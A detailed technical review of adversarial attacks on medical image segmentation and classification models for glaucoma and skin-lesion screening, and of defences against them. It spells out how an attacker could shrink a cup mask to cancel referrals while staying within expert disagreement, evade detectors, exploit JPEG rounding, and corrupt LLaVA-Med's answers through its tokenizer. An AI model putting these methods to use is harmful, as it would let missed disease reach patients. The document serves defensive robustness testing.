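As a rule of thumb, clinicians commonly suspect glaucoma when the vertical cup-to-disc ratio is above about 0.6 or 0.7, or when it differs by 0.2 or more between a patient's two eyes. Virbukaitė (2025) notes in *Methodology for Applying Deep Learning Algorithms for Glaucoma Identification* that studies and guidelines differ both in the cut-off and in whether they compare heights, widths or areas. Virbukaitė proposes common thresholds for classifying eyes as normal, suspect or glaucoma, and finds the vertical ratio the most consistent of the three versions.

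Redrawing the cup in one eye from 0.50 to 0.70 can produce both warning signs, because the other eye still measures 0.50. Hiding disease takes more care, because if both eyes measure 0.70 and the attacker lowers only one to 0.50, the difference between the eyes is itself a warning sign.

An attack can also be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors. *A retrospective comparison of deep learning to manual annotations* (iChallenge-GON study group, 2020) evaluated a model against outlines by seven ophthalmologists on 1,200 photographs. The model's Dice score was 0.938 for the disc and 0.801 for the cup, and its cup-to-disc ratio was wrong by 0.077 on average. In the earlier screening example, an attacker had to lower a ratio by only 0.058 to prevent a referral, so a reviewer who found that one wrong ratio would have no reason to suspect tampering.

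The group also tested how well the ratio alone separates eyes with glaucoma from other eyes. Sensitivity, the share of eyes with glaucoma correctly flagged, was 85.0%. Specificity, the share of other eyes correctly cleared, was 85.3%. In that collection, which has 120 eyes with glaucoma and 1,080 without, those rates would mean 18 missed cases and 159 false alarms even without an attack on the model.

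Follow-up is even harder because it compares two measurements. If the errors at two visits are independent and typically about 0.077, the error in the difference between them is typically about 0.11 (0.077 × √2). An attacker could use an error of that size to hide a real increase of 0.1. The errors may partly cancel if the model makes similar errors on the same eye each time, so a tester should measure how much they cancel on repeat photographs.

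Other measurements are sensitive to different mistakes. *Rim-to-Disc Ratio Outperforms Cup-to-Disc Ratio for Glaucoma Prescreening* found that the rim-to-disc ratio, which divides the rim's width by the disc's diameter, graded severity more accurately than the cup-to-disc ratio. In the example above, the narrowest part of the true rim is 50 pixels, or 0.25 of the disc's diameter. Drawing the cup at 140 pixels reduces this to 0.15. Moving the disc 60 pixels sideways had no effect on the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, but it is the most serious mistake for the rim-to-disc ratio, because the cup then extends 10 pixels past the disc's edge and leaves no rim on that side.

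### Staying within expert disagreement

A wrong mask is hardest to challenge when a competent person might have drawn it. Virbukaitė compared disc and cup outlines by five experts and found statistically significant differences between them. *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma* describes agreement among experts on detecting glaucoma from the optic nerve as "barely moderate". Statistical significance doesn't show how far apart the outlines were, and the second finding concerns diagnosis rather than borders. But both findings suggest that a second opinion won't reliably expose a small change in a mask.

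Suppose five experts outline the same eye and their cup-to-disc ratios are 0.60, 0.64, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.72. The median is 0.67, which is above a referral cut-off of 0.65. An attacker who forces a ratio of 0.61 cancels the referral, but the ratio is still above the lowest expert's. On a disc 120 rows tall, this attack shortens the cup from 80 rows to 73.

A tester can run this attack with ASMA. Ozbulak and colleagues drew its target masks at random from other images, but the tester can instead use the outline from whichever expert puts the patient on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the model outputs that mask, anyone who objects to it is disagreeing with an expert. The test requires each expert's separate outline, because an average or a majority vote hides how much the experts differ.

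Skin lesions often have blurred edges, which leaves similar room. At 20 pixels per millimetre, a mask that shows a 5.8 mm lesion as 6.1 mm moves the border outwards by three pixels on each side. Dermatologists' disagreement about the border will vary with how sharp each lesion's edge is, so whether it exceeds three pixels should be measured on the lesions in the test.

### What happens to the mask next

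Some systems report the cup-to-disc ratio and also run a classifier. Senthil, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Medios Glaucoma AI, in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI on a smartphone*. The software runs on a portable fundus camera built around a phone. One network finds the disc, crops the photograph around it, outlines the disc and cup, and calculates the vertical ratio (vCDR). Another network classifies the image. The system then classifies the patient as "glaucoma", "disc suspect or high vCDR" or "no glaucoma", based on the worse eye.

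The name of the middle group suggests that a high ratio can be enough to get a patient referred. If so, an attacker could cause a false referral just by enlarging the cup in one eye, but to prevent a referral they would have to both shrink the cup and fool the classifier in every eye that would otherwise trigger one. This is more work, but both networks take the same photograph as input, so the attacker could add the two losses and run PGD on the sum. An attacker who fools only the segmentation network may leave a contradictory report, such as a ratio of 0.45 beside the word "glaucoma", which software could flag.

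A classifier that uses several measurements from the mask provides a similar check. The two spikes in the first example raise the vertical ratio from 0.50 to 0.70 but leave the area ratio at 0.25. To keep the two ratios consistent, an attacker has to change the whole cup, which means flipping thousands of pixel labels instead of 40.

The position of the disc may matter even when nobody measures the mask. *Evaluation of an offline, artificial intelligence system for referable glaucoma screening*, an earlier study of the Medios system, describes a model that locates the centre of the disc. The software crops the image around that point and passes the crop to both the segmentation network and the classifier. For example, if the disc is 200 pixels wide and the crop 400, an error of 60 pixels leaves the whole disc in view and may do little harm, although a disc mask shifted that far would have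 an IoU of 0.45, a serious failure by overlap. Beyond 100 pixels the crop starts to cut off the disc, and at 300 the disc is entirely outside it.

### How far marketed systems use segmentation

Makers of glaucoma software mostly describe it as detecting disease rather than segmenting images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil et al., 2025) found 36 AI products for eye images approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Twelve of the products that read fundus photographs list glaucoma among their targets, and the review describes all twelve as detecting or screening for it. The seven products it lists for segmentation all read optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section.

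This doesn't settle what the software does internally. Both networks in the Medios glaucoma system would fit the description "detects glaucoma", although one of them draws masks. Ong and colleagues could not determine the model type for five of the 36 products and found no description of the architecture for 11 of the 29 deep-learning products. Direct classification is probably common, but nobody can give a reliable percentage from public documents.

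Classifying directly appears to be more accurate than relying on the ratio alone. *Progress in the Synthesis of Evidence in Glaucoma* cites a pooled analysis of 48 studies in which deep learning on fundus photographs detected glaucoma with 92% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Both are higher than the 85% that the iChallenge-GON group obtained from the ratio. The comparison is loose because the patients and the definitions of glaucoma differ, but a classifier can also use signs outside the disc, such as thinning of the surrounding nerve fibres.

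Approval varies by country, and lists of approved devices are easy to misread. Healio (2023) reported that EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, gained European approval to detect glaucoma as well as diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration. *Global approval and certification of ophthalmic AI devices* (Grzybowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists all three diseases for EyeArt beside a "yes" for US clearance. But according to the review by Ong and colleagues, EyeArt's US clearance and the other two US authorisations cover only diabetic retinopathy.

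The US situation had changed little by the summer of 2026. The FDA cleared iPredict-DR on 2 July as a device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. In Australia, the same maker's iPredict is also approved for glaucoma, according to Grzybowski and colleagues. The FDA database also lists the camera that runs the Medios glaucoma software, but as an ophthalmic camera, which is not a clearance for the software's diagnosis. Glaucoma Today, a magazine for eye doctors, argues that makers can't simply carry over the autonomous approach from diabetic retinopathy, which has visible signs such as bleeding, because glaucoma is more complex to diagnose.

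Public evidence on skin-lesion products is more limited. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's summary, counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June. Only two created new device categories, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burn wounds. Neither concerns moles, though a skin-lesion product could also gain clearance in an existing category. It is unclear how many marketed skin systems draw a border around the lesion, so a buyer has to ask the maker whether the system produces a mask and which results depend on it.

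### Attacks on classifiers

Models that classify images without segmenting them are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks to classify dermoscopic images as benign or malignant, using 2,637 images for training and 660 for testing. Each network took the whole image as input, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, without outlining the lesion. The table gives their accuracy on unaltered images and under white-box attacks at ε = 4/255. "Auto-CE" is a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss that adjusts its step size automatically.

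| Network | Unaltered | One-step FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 47.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

At an accuracy of zero, the network classifies every malignant lesion as benign and every benign lesion as malignant. A clinic that tested ResNet50 only with FGSM would have concluded that it still classified two-thirds of patients correctly.

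The exact figures deserve some caution because Neethunath and colleagues trained each network only once. In the same benchmark, a hardened ResNet50 also scored 60% on unaltered images but 83% under FGSM, when an attack would normally lower the score. Still, the sharp drop in the ordinary networks' performance agrees with earlier work, including the PGD attack by Dong and colleagues that reduced a fundus classifier's accuracy to zero at 8/255.

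Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked classifiers for fundus photographs, dermoscopic images and chest X-rays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A direct attack reduced the AUC to 0.00 on all three collections at every perturbation budget they tried, so the classifiers gave every healthy image a higher disease score than every diseased one. The budgets use a pixel scale from −1 to 1, where 2/255 is one grey level in an ordinary image file.

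The lesion U-Net that Dong and colleagues tested was more robust to a change of that size, with a Dice score of about 0.67, but that may not help a patient whose measurement is near a cut-off.

The main experiment by Loughzali and colleagues shows that the damage from an attack depends heavily on the next step in the pipeline. They studied tokenizers, which convert an image into a short sequence of codes for another model to read. The diagnosis can then be predicted from an image reconstructed from the codes or from the codes themselves. For MedITok, a medical tokenizer, an attack aimed at the reconstructed image cut the image classifier's AUC from 0.954 to 0.000, but classification from the codes kept an AUC of 0.744. A different attack, which needed neither the diagnosis nor the classifier, left the AUC at 0.923 for the reconstructed image but cut it to 0.239 for the codes.

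A control attack changed about 99% of the codes but shifted the underlying features less, and the AUC for classification from the codes stayed at 0.868. The number of changed codes was therefore as poor a guide to diagnostic harm as the number of changed pixels in a mask.

The attack also corrupted written answers from LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses the MedITok tokenizer to process them. After a perturbation of about four grey levels, only 1% of its answers remained correct. It described advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant lesion benign. The control attack left 98% of the answers intact, and random noise of the same size was harmless. The test covered one model and a small set of images, but the attack required only the tokenizer's public weights.

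Cruder methods also do some harm. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, added noise to skin images without using the classifier's gradients, and accuracy fell by up to 23.75%. In one version, they used a segmentation mask from the Segment Anything family to choose where to put the noise. Strong enough noise will spoil any classifier, so such a result is weak evidence about hidden attacks unless people fail to see the noise.

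### Whether a clinician would notice

A clinician can catch the problem by noticing that the photograph was altered or that the mask doesn't fit it. Researchers studying attacks have written much more about whether the alteration is noticeable. Dong and colleagues write that adversarial images easily pass a manual check because they look like the originals. That is a reasonable inference from the size of the changes, but it doesn't come from testing clinicians. Neethunath and colleagues summarise one attack that altered the texture of CT scans and reportedly deceived practitioners as well as segmentation models. CT scans are grey and grainy, so this doesn't show that a dermatologist would miss specks on smooth skin.

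The seven-row change that prevents a referral is harder to spot than a badly misplaced mask. If the software displays a 256-row crop 10 cm high on the screen, each edge of the cup moves by about 1.4 mm. The clinician would have to notice that shift on a blurry boundary without having seen the correct outline, and even experts who draw the boundary from scratch disagree about where it is.

A fair test would therefore mix correct masks, masks with the model's ordinary errors and masks from an attack, and ask clinicians to accept or correct each one. It should compare how often they correct the attacked masks with how often they correct the masks with ordinary errors. If the rates are equal, the display offers no special protection against tampering. The test should also record whether each correction moves the measurement back to the right side of the cut-off, since a clinician might adjust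 the outline slightly and still leave the patient without a referral.

Showing only the ratio removes this chance. A ratio of 0.61 looks plausible on its own, and a clinician can judge it only by going back to the photograph.

### Other findings that could expose the error

False alarms are easier to catch than missed disease, because they lead to more tests.

| Forced error | Likely next step | What could expose it |
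|---|---|---|
| Cup too large | Referral to a specialist | Eye pressure, visual field and OCT that don't fit glaucoma |
| Cup too small | No referral | OCT or a visual-field test, if someone orders one for another reason |
| Lesion too large | Removal or biopsy | A ruler beforehand; the laboratory report afterwards |
| Lesion too small | No biopsy | A ruler, a dermatologist's examination, or later growth |

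When a patient is referred because of an enlarged cup, the specialist who examines them doesn't depend on the altered photograph. The OCT machine takes its own scan, so an attacker who can alter only the fundus photograph can't make the scan match it. The patient loses time and may worry needlessly, but is unlikely to be treated for a disease they don't have unless the other results are also ambiguous.

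Shrinking the segmented cup prevents those tests. Eye pressure is the easiest to measure at a screening visit, but it is a weak safeguard. *Lightweight Optic Disc and Optic Cup Segmentation Based on MobileNetv3* notes that many glaucoma patients show little change in pressure. According to *An Automatic Image Processing System for Glaucoma Screening*, visual-field testing needs equipment that is usually available only in large specialist hospitals. Patients without access to such hospitals therefore depend most on the photograph and are the least likely to get a second test.

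A case missed because of an attack would not stand out afterwards either. Senthil and colleagues, several of whom work for the system's makers, tested it on 162 patients who needed referral, and it missed 14 without any attack. Nine of the 14 had definite glaucoma, which was advanced in three. A clinic that later discovered one more missed patient would naturally attribute the miss to a poor photograph or an unusual disc.

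The Medios report recommends a check-up after a year for patients it clears. Senthil and colleagues argue that an early case is unlikely to progress to near-blindness in that time. The follow-up check-up therefore limits the harm from a single altered photograph, provided the patient comes back. It protects less against an insurer's employee who handles the photographs every year and can alter the next one too.

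The easiest way to check the size of a skin lesion is with a ruler. Anyone in the room with the patient can see within seconds that a mole outlined as 7 mm across is really 5 mm, but an insurer's reviewer who has only the image can't. A biopsy gives a much firmer answer about cancer, but a benign result wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the outline. If the mask makes a melanoma look small and regular, doctors may not biopsy it until they or the patient notice it growing.

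## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

Developers can defend a segmentation model by changing how they train it, redesigning the network, cleaning each image before the network processes it, or rejecting images that seem altered. Any of these defences can do well in a published test and still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the perturbation to beat it. Several of the best results below come from tests whose attacks were not designed to beat the defence or may have been too weak.

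### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image. With θ for the weights, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the training images, Dong and colleagues express this as

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

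For each batch of images, the software runs an attack such as PGD to raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with the correct masks still as the target. Over many rounds, the network learns to rely less on patterns that a change of a few grey levels can reverse. But PGD only approximates the maximum in the formula, so a better attack may find perturbations that the training missed.

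Dong and colleagues trained their skin-lesion U-Net this way on ISIC 2017, with perturbations of up to 8/255. On unaltered images, its mean Dice score was 0.867, compared with 0.883 for the ordinary U-Net. The table shows the hardened model's scores under attack.

| ε | White-box: cross-entropy | White-box: IoU loss | White-box: Dice loss | Transfer: cross-entropy | Transfer: IoU loss | Transfer: Dice loss |
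|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| 2/255 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| 4/255 | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| 8/255 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.861 |

Under the Dice-loss attack at 8/255, the ordinary U-Net scored 0.14 and the hardened one scores 0.69. The transfer attacks lower the score by at most 0.02.

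A segmentation with a Dice score of 0.69 can still lead to a wrong clinical finding. If all the error came from the predicted outline being too large by the same amount all round, a 5 mm lesion would measure 6.9 mm at 8/255 and 6.1 mm at 4/255, both above the 6 mm cut-off. On unaltered images, the same extreme assumption gives 5.7 mm, below the cut-off.

The white-box scores are also upper limits. Dong and colleagues tested their classifiers with five kinds of attack but their segmentation models only with PGD, using 20 steps. Street-scene tests by Gu and colleagues showed that testing with such a short attack can make a hardened model look much more robust than it is. The transfer scores are limited because the benchmark describes no test with a hardened substitute, which an attacker who knew about the defence could train.

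Training took 148.5 seconds per pass through the skin images instead of 13.8, or about four hours instead of 23 minutes for 100 passes on one Nvidia A100 processor. That is manageable for a small U-Net, but an elevenfold increase would be a serious expense for a foundation model. The finished network runs as fast as before.

The benchmark includes no hardened model for the optic disc or cup, but its classifier results suggest that hardening can reduce accuracy on unaltered images more for fundus photographs than for skin images. Adversarial training lowered a two-class fundus classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 71.3% to 58.8%, or 30 more mistakes on 240 photographs. The skin classifier's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.2%. A glaucoma model may therefore lose more accuracy than the lesion U-Net did.

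Training against smaller perturbations can reduce the loss of performance on unaltered images. When Dong and colleagues halved the perturbation limit used to train a chest X-ray classifier from 8/255 to 4/255, its AUC on unaltered images rose from 71.4% to 73.6%, above the 71.0% from ordinary training. Its AUC under attack at 8/255 fell from 35.5% to 30.4%. Their survey also describes a method that adjusts the limit for each training image, on the theory that excessively strong perturbations distort what the model learns. The training limit should therefore follow from the threat model. If the clinic keeps the original photograph and could compare it with the altered one, training at 8/255 may provide more protection than it needs.

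Adversarial training has also helped on three-dimensional scans. In *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that it greatly improved the robustness of a network that outlines the pancreas in CT scans. In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) train on perturbations of a scan's frequency components instead of its pixels, and report a better balance between accuracy on attacked and unattacked scans. This matters here because training against pixel changes may leave a model vulnerable to coarser patterns.

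### Redesigning the network

A more robust architecture would avoid the cost of attacking every training image. He, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Local Context Encoder*, propose a module that lets each position in a feature map draw on every other position, not just on its neighbours. Write xᵢ for the features at position i, and a, b and g for transformations that the network learns. The module computes

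yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g(xⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(a(xᵢ) · b(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(a(xᵢ) · b(xₖ))

The weight wᵢⱼ is large when positions i and j have similar features, so yᵢ is an average dominated by the parts of the image most similar to position i. The network adds a transformed version of yᵢ to the original features. It then compares the features with a learned set of typical patterns and uses the result to strengthen or weaken whole feature maps.

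He et al. argue that averaging dilutes the noise at any one position, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Averaging does dilute random noise, but it doesn't remove a computed perturbation that pushes many similar positions in the same direction.

He and colleagues nevertheless report a Dice score of 0.801 at ε = 32/255 on the 379 test images of the ISBI 2016 skin-lesion collection, compared with 0.907 without an attack. On chest X-rays, the score fell only from 0.971 to 0.963. They used ordinary training, and their network was also the most accurate of the six they compared on unaltered skin images. Taken at face value, these results mean that the new design withstands a perturbation four times as large as the one that reduced the adversarially trained U-Net's score to 0.69.

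The attack was probably too weak to support that claim. It was an iterative version of FGSM that moved each colour value by one level per step and took 36 steps at ε = 32. A value moving steadily in one direction needs 32 steps to reach the limit, which leaves four for corrections. At ε = 8, the attack took ten steps. He and colleagues do not describe random restarts or an attack designed around the module.

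The target was the inverse of the true mask, with the lesion marked as skin and the skin as lesion. One advantage of this target is that, with cross-entropy loss, the attack concentrates on pixels whose labels it has not yet flipped, because those pixels have the most influence. But it also tries to flip confidently classified background pixels far from the lesion. In the earlier 10,000-pixel image, reaching the inverted mask requires flipping all 10,000 labels, although erasing the 800-pixel lesion would be enough to reduce Dice to zero. An attack aimed at an empty mask would be an easier and more damaging test.

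The large perturbation budget is another reason to doubt the Dice score of 0.80 at ε = 32. If a lesion is 50 levels darker than the surrounding skin, an attacker with 32 levels available can remove the contrast by brightening the lesion by 25 and darkening the skin by 25. A network could then find the lesion only by its texture. Unless most lesions in the collection have much stronger contrast, the score suggests that the attack missed the worst perturbations.

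The module may well help somewhat. The same attack ruined the lesion masks of the five other networks, and adding the module to those networks improved their results on chest X-rays. A developer who wants to use it should repeat the test with several hundred steps, a Dice loss and an empty target mask.

### Cleaning the image first

Cleaning the input is practical because the model does not need retraining. Dong and colleagues describe a compression method by Qi Liu and colleagues that modifies JPEG and needs little computation. It replaces JPEG's usual rounding steps, which are designed for human vision, with steps that remove perturbations while limiting the accuracy lost to rounding.

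Qi Liu and colleagues tested the method on ISIC skin lesions and the optic disc, the same two tasks as in the ASMA experiments. They report very good recovery of attacked masks with only a marginal loss on unaltered images. However, the original version of ASMA is fairly easy to counter with compression because its typical changes are so small.

An attacker who knows the rounding steps can exploit them. Suppose the step for one pattern is 20. If the original value is 23 and the perturbation adds 6, both 23 and 29 round to 20 and the perturbation disappears. If the original value is 27, it also rounds to 20, but adding 6 gives 33, which rounds to 40, so compression turns a change of 6 into a change of 20. The attacker can look for values near a rounding boundary and alter those.

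A trained network can also remove the perturbation. Dong and colleagues describe a method in which one U-Net cleans the image before another model segments it. They tested it against DAG and iterative FGSM attacks, and list fundus photographs among the test data. Diffusion models use a more elaborate process, adding random noise to mask the perturbation and then reconstructing a clean image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) points out that this often damages the image's normal content. In glaucoma screening, that could include the faint edge of the cup. A reconstruction that looks natural but moves this edge by a few rows of pixels would cause the kind of segmentation error that the defence is meant to prevent.

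*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* provides the most detailed test of simple cleaning. It used two query attacks on a U-Net, each limited to 500 queries per ultrasound clip. One added grainy noise near the border of the predicted mask, imitating the speckle normally found in ultrasound images. The other disturbed a middle band of the image's frequency components.

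The study tested three defences. The first averaged the model's output over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of the image. The second applied a fixed blur and then a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The third combined five copies with random shifts, noise and brightness changes, and gave more weight to pixels on which the copies agreed. The table shows mean Dice scores on 31 nodules.

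| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random rescaling and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted combination of copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Denoising recovered about 0.10 of the 0.29 lost to the speckle attack. None of the defences gave a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack, probably because its pattern overlaps with normal tissue texture.

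The study describes the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as negligible, since no defence lowered Dice by more than about 0.003. However, denoising enlarged the outlines. The share of true nodule pixels that the model found rose from 76% to 81%, but the share of its marked pixels that were correct fell from 81% to 76%. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two borders are while ignoring the most extreme 5% of points, increased from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. Under the speckle attack, denoising raised the Dice score but also increased the border distance from 47.6 to 49.6 pixels. Software that measures a cup's height or a lesion's diameter could therefore be less accurate with denoising than without it.

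The test was also easier than the attacks a real service would face. The study computed each perturbation against the undefended model and then passed it through the defences. It calls this realistic because the attacker may not know about the defences, but an attacker who works by querying the service doesn't need to know. If the service cleans every submission, it cleans the attacker's queries too, so the search favours changes that survive cleaning. Repeating the attack on the defended model would have been the natural test, and the study acknowledges that an adaptive attack might be more effective.

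### Filtering inside the network

In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build the filter into the network. A Haar wavelet transform turns each 2 × 2 square of values, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, into four numbers. The first, (a + b + c + d)/2, measures the overall level. Two others measure horizontal and vertical differences, and the last, (a − b − c + d)/2, measures the difference between the two diagonals. The network keeps the overall level, learns how much of the horizontal and vertical differences to retain, discards the diagonal difference and reconstructs the image.

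A perturbation that adds 1, −1, −1 and 1 to the four values changes only the diagonal number, so the filter removes it completely. One that adds 1 to all four changes only the overall level, so it passes through intact. An attacker can therefore avoid the filter by changing all four values in a square by the same amount. Attacks in coarse patterns are a realistic concern, because Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) report high success rates when attacking the low, middle and high frequency bands of medical scans in *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*. Lu's design also feeds the unfiltered image into the network alongside the filtered one, so even diagonal patterns can reach the network.

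The design also adds small random noise to the features during training and includes a block that gathers context along long, thin strips. These two additions account for most of the benefit. On thyroid ultrasound images, the baseline's Dice score under PGD was 40.6%. It rose to 50.2% with the strip block, to 62.8% when the training noise was added, and to 65.4% when the wavelet filter that gives the method its name was added as well.

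On CT scans of lung nodules, Lu and colleagues combined the design with adversarial training.

| Model | Dice without attack | Dice under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7% | 37.6% |
| U-Net with adversarial training | – | 76.3% |
| Wavelet design | 87.3% | 69.5% |
| Wavelet design with adversarial training | – | 87.1% |

The last result would be remarkable if the attack was strong, because the attacked score is only 0.2 points below the same design's score without adversarial training or an attack. Lu and colleagues call the attack's budget and step size standard but give neither number, so readers can't tell whether the network resisted a serious attack or the attack was too weak. Adding noise to the features during training can also change the gradients that PGD follows, so this design needs testing with other kinds of attack before anyone relies on it. It would also need testing on photographs,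 because both published image types are greyscale and ultrasound has its own characteristic noise.

### Detecting altered images

A detector is meant to identify suspicious inputs without changing the segmentation model. Dong and colleagues found few detectors for medical segmentation. They describe one by Park and colleagues that converts the image to its frequency components and tries to reconstruct them. A network trained to reconstruct normal images should do worse on altered ones, so a large reconstruction error marks the input as suspicious. A second network, the reformer, moves the image closer to the normal pattern before segmentation. The system works with an existing model, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that the detector reconstructs well.

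Checking the mask is simpler. Software can require a single connected region, a smooth border, a normal area and a cup that lies inside the disc. These rules catch many untargeted attacks, whose masks are often ragged or scattered. But they test only whether the outline could belong to some patient, not whether it shows where this patient's cup ends. A targeted attack can produce the current patient's mask with the cup seven rows shorter, or another patient's mask, which passes because it is a real outline.

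To catch a believable but false mask, the software has to compare it with something else, such as a second segmentation of the photograph by a model of a different design. Bortsova and colleagues found that targeted perturbations transfer poorly, so the second model would often draw the original outline, which would differ from the altered one. This check works best for large changes, because ordinary errors can also make two models' outlines differ by enough to change a referral. An attacker who has both models can also fool them together by attacking the sum of their losses.

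False alarms limit the usefulness of every detector. Suppose one image in 10,000 is altered, and the detector catches 99% of altered images but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 images, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A clinic that investigates every alarm will spend nearly all of that effort on ordinary images. If staff start ignoring the alarms, the detector no longer protects the clinic. Testers should therefore report what share of attacks the detector catches at a false-alarm rate the clinic could tolerate.

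### Running an adaptive attack

Dong and colleagues argue that standard tests in this field need adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence. The principle is to attack the whole system at once. Let g be the cleaning step, D the detector's alarm score and t the mask that the attacker wants. The tester searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

L(f(g(x + δ)), t) + c · D(x + δ), where no value in δ exceeds ε

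The constant c sets the weight placed on avoiding the detector during the search. The tester tries several values, because if c is too small, the image produces the intended mask but triggers the detector, and if c is too large, the mask doesn't change. An image counts as a success only if it produces the intended mask without triggering the detector.

Gradients pass through blurring without difficulty, but the rounding in JPEG compression blocks them. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The tester can run the real compression when computing the output and treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it is often good enough to guide the search.

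A defence with random steps has to be tested differently. A gradient computed for one random blur may be useless for the next, so the tester averages the gradients over, for example, 20 random draws at each step of the attack. The success rate also has to allow for repeated attempts. If a perturbed image works on 30% of submissions and the attacker can submit it five times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 83%.

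Adversarial training adds no separate component to bypass, so the tester needs an attack with more steps, random restarts and several loss functions, as in the SEA attack of Croce and colleagues. For network modules such as the non-local encoder or the wavelet filter, it is also worth attacking the features inside the network and restricting some perturbations to coarse patterns.

In the glaucoma example, the full test would set t to the true mask with a shorter cup, include every cleaning step and detector, and run the finished file through the real software. The result would be the share of patients whose referral disappeared without an alarm.

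### Signs of false robustness

Some defences stop attacks by making the gradient useless, even though damaging perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. The loss may be almost flat around the image, so that PGD has no direction to follow, or so jagged that the direction changes at each step. An attacker using another search method can still find a damaging perturbation.

The results of a test often give this away.

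| Observation | Why it is suspicious | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD can take the same step and then improve on it | PGD with smaller steps and restarts |
| A transfer or query attack beats the white-box attack | Someone with the weights can do anything an outsider can | A white-box attack started from the outsider's perturbation |
| Random changes find failures that PGD missed | PGD is searching in the wrong places | A query attack with a larger number of submissions |
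| The score stays high at a very large ε | The attacker should be able to erase the structure | An attack aimed at an empty mask |
| Attacked and unattacked scores are almost equal | Even good defences usually lose accuracy under attack | Other losses, then an adaptive attack |

These signs can also appear in models without any defence. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, an undefended two-class skin classifier kept 12.8% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255 but only 2.9% under a query attack, so PGD had clearly missed many damaging perturbations. Against the adversarially trained version of the same classifier, the query attack was the weakest, as expected. Accuracy was 40.0% under the query attack, 35.1% under white-box PGD and 34.8% under a stronger combination of attacks. This makes it less likely that adversarial training had merely hidden the gradients, although the benchmark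 did not include a query attack on the segmentation models.

### Certified segmentation

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee against every perturbation up to a stated size. The most practical method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and segments them all. It then counts how often each label occurs at each pixel. The final mask gives each pixel its most common label if that label is frequent enough, and otherwise leaves the pixel undecided.

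Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, and that a pixel gets the label "cup" in at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. No perturbation with an L2 distance below R can then change the winning label:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.67 for a share of 75% and 2.33 for 99%. The guarantee works because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original, so the votes can change only by a limited amount. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies equally to a U-Net and a foundation model.

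With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a share of 75%, R is 0.17. For a 256 × 256 colour image, this covers a change of one grey level in about 1,850 of the 196,608 colour values, or just under 1%. Changing every value by one level gives an L2 distance of 1.7, which is far outside the guarantee. ASMA's average perturbation for the optic disc was 2.47. Covering it with a share of 99% would require a σ of about 1.06, so the typical noise would be larger than the range from black to white.

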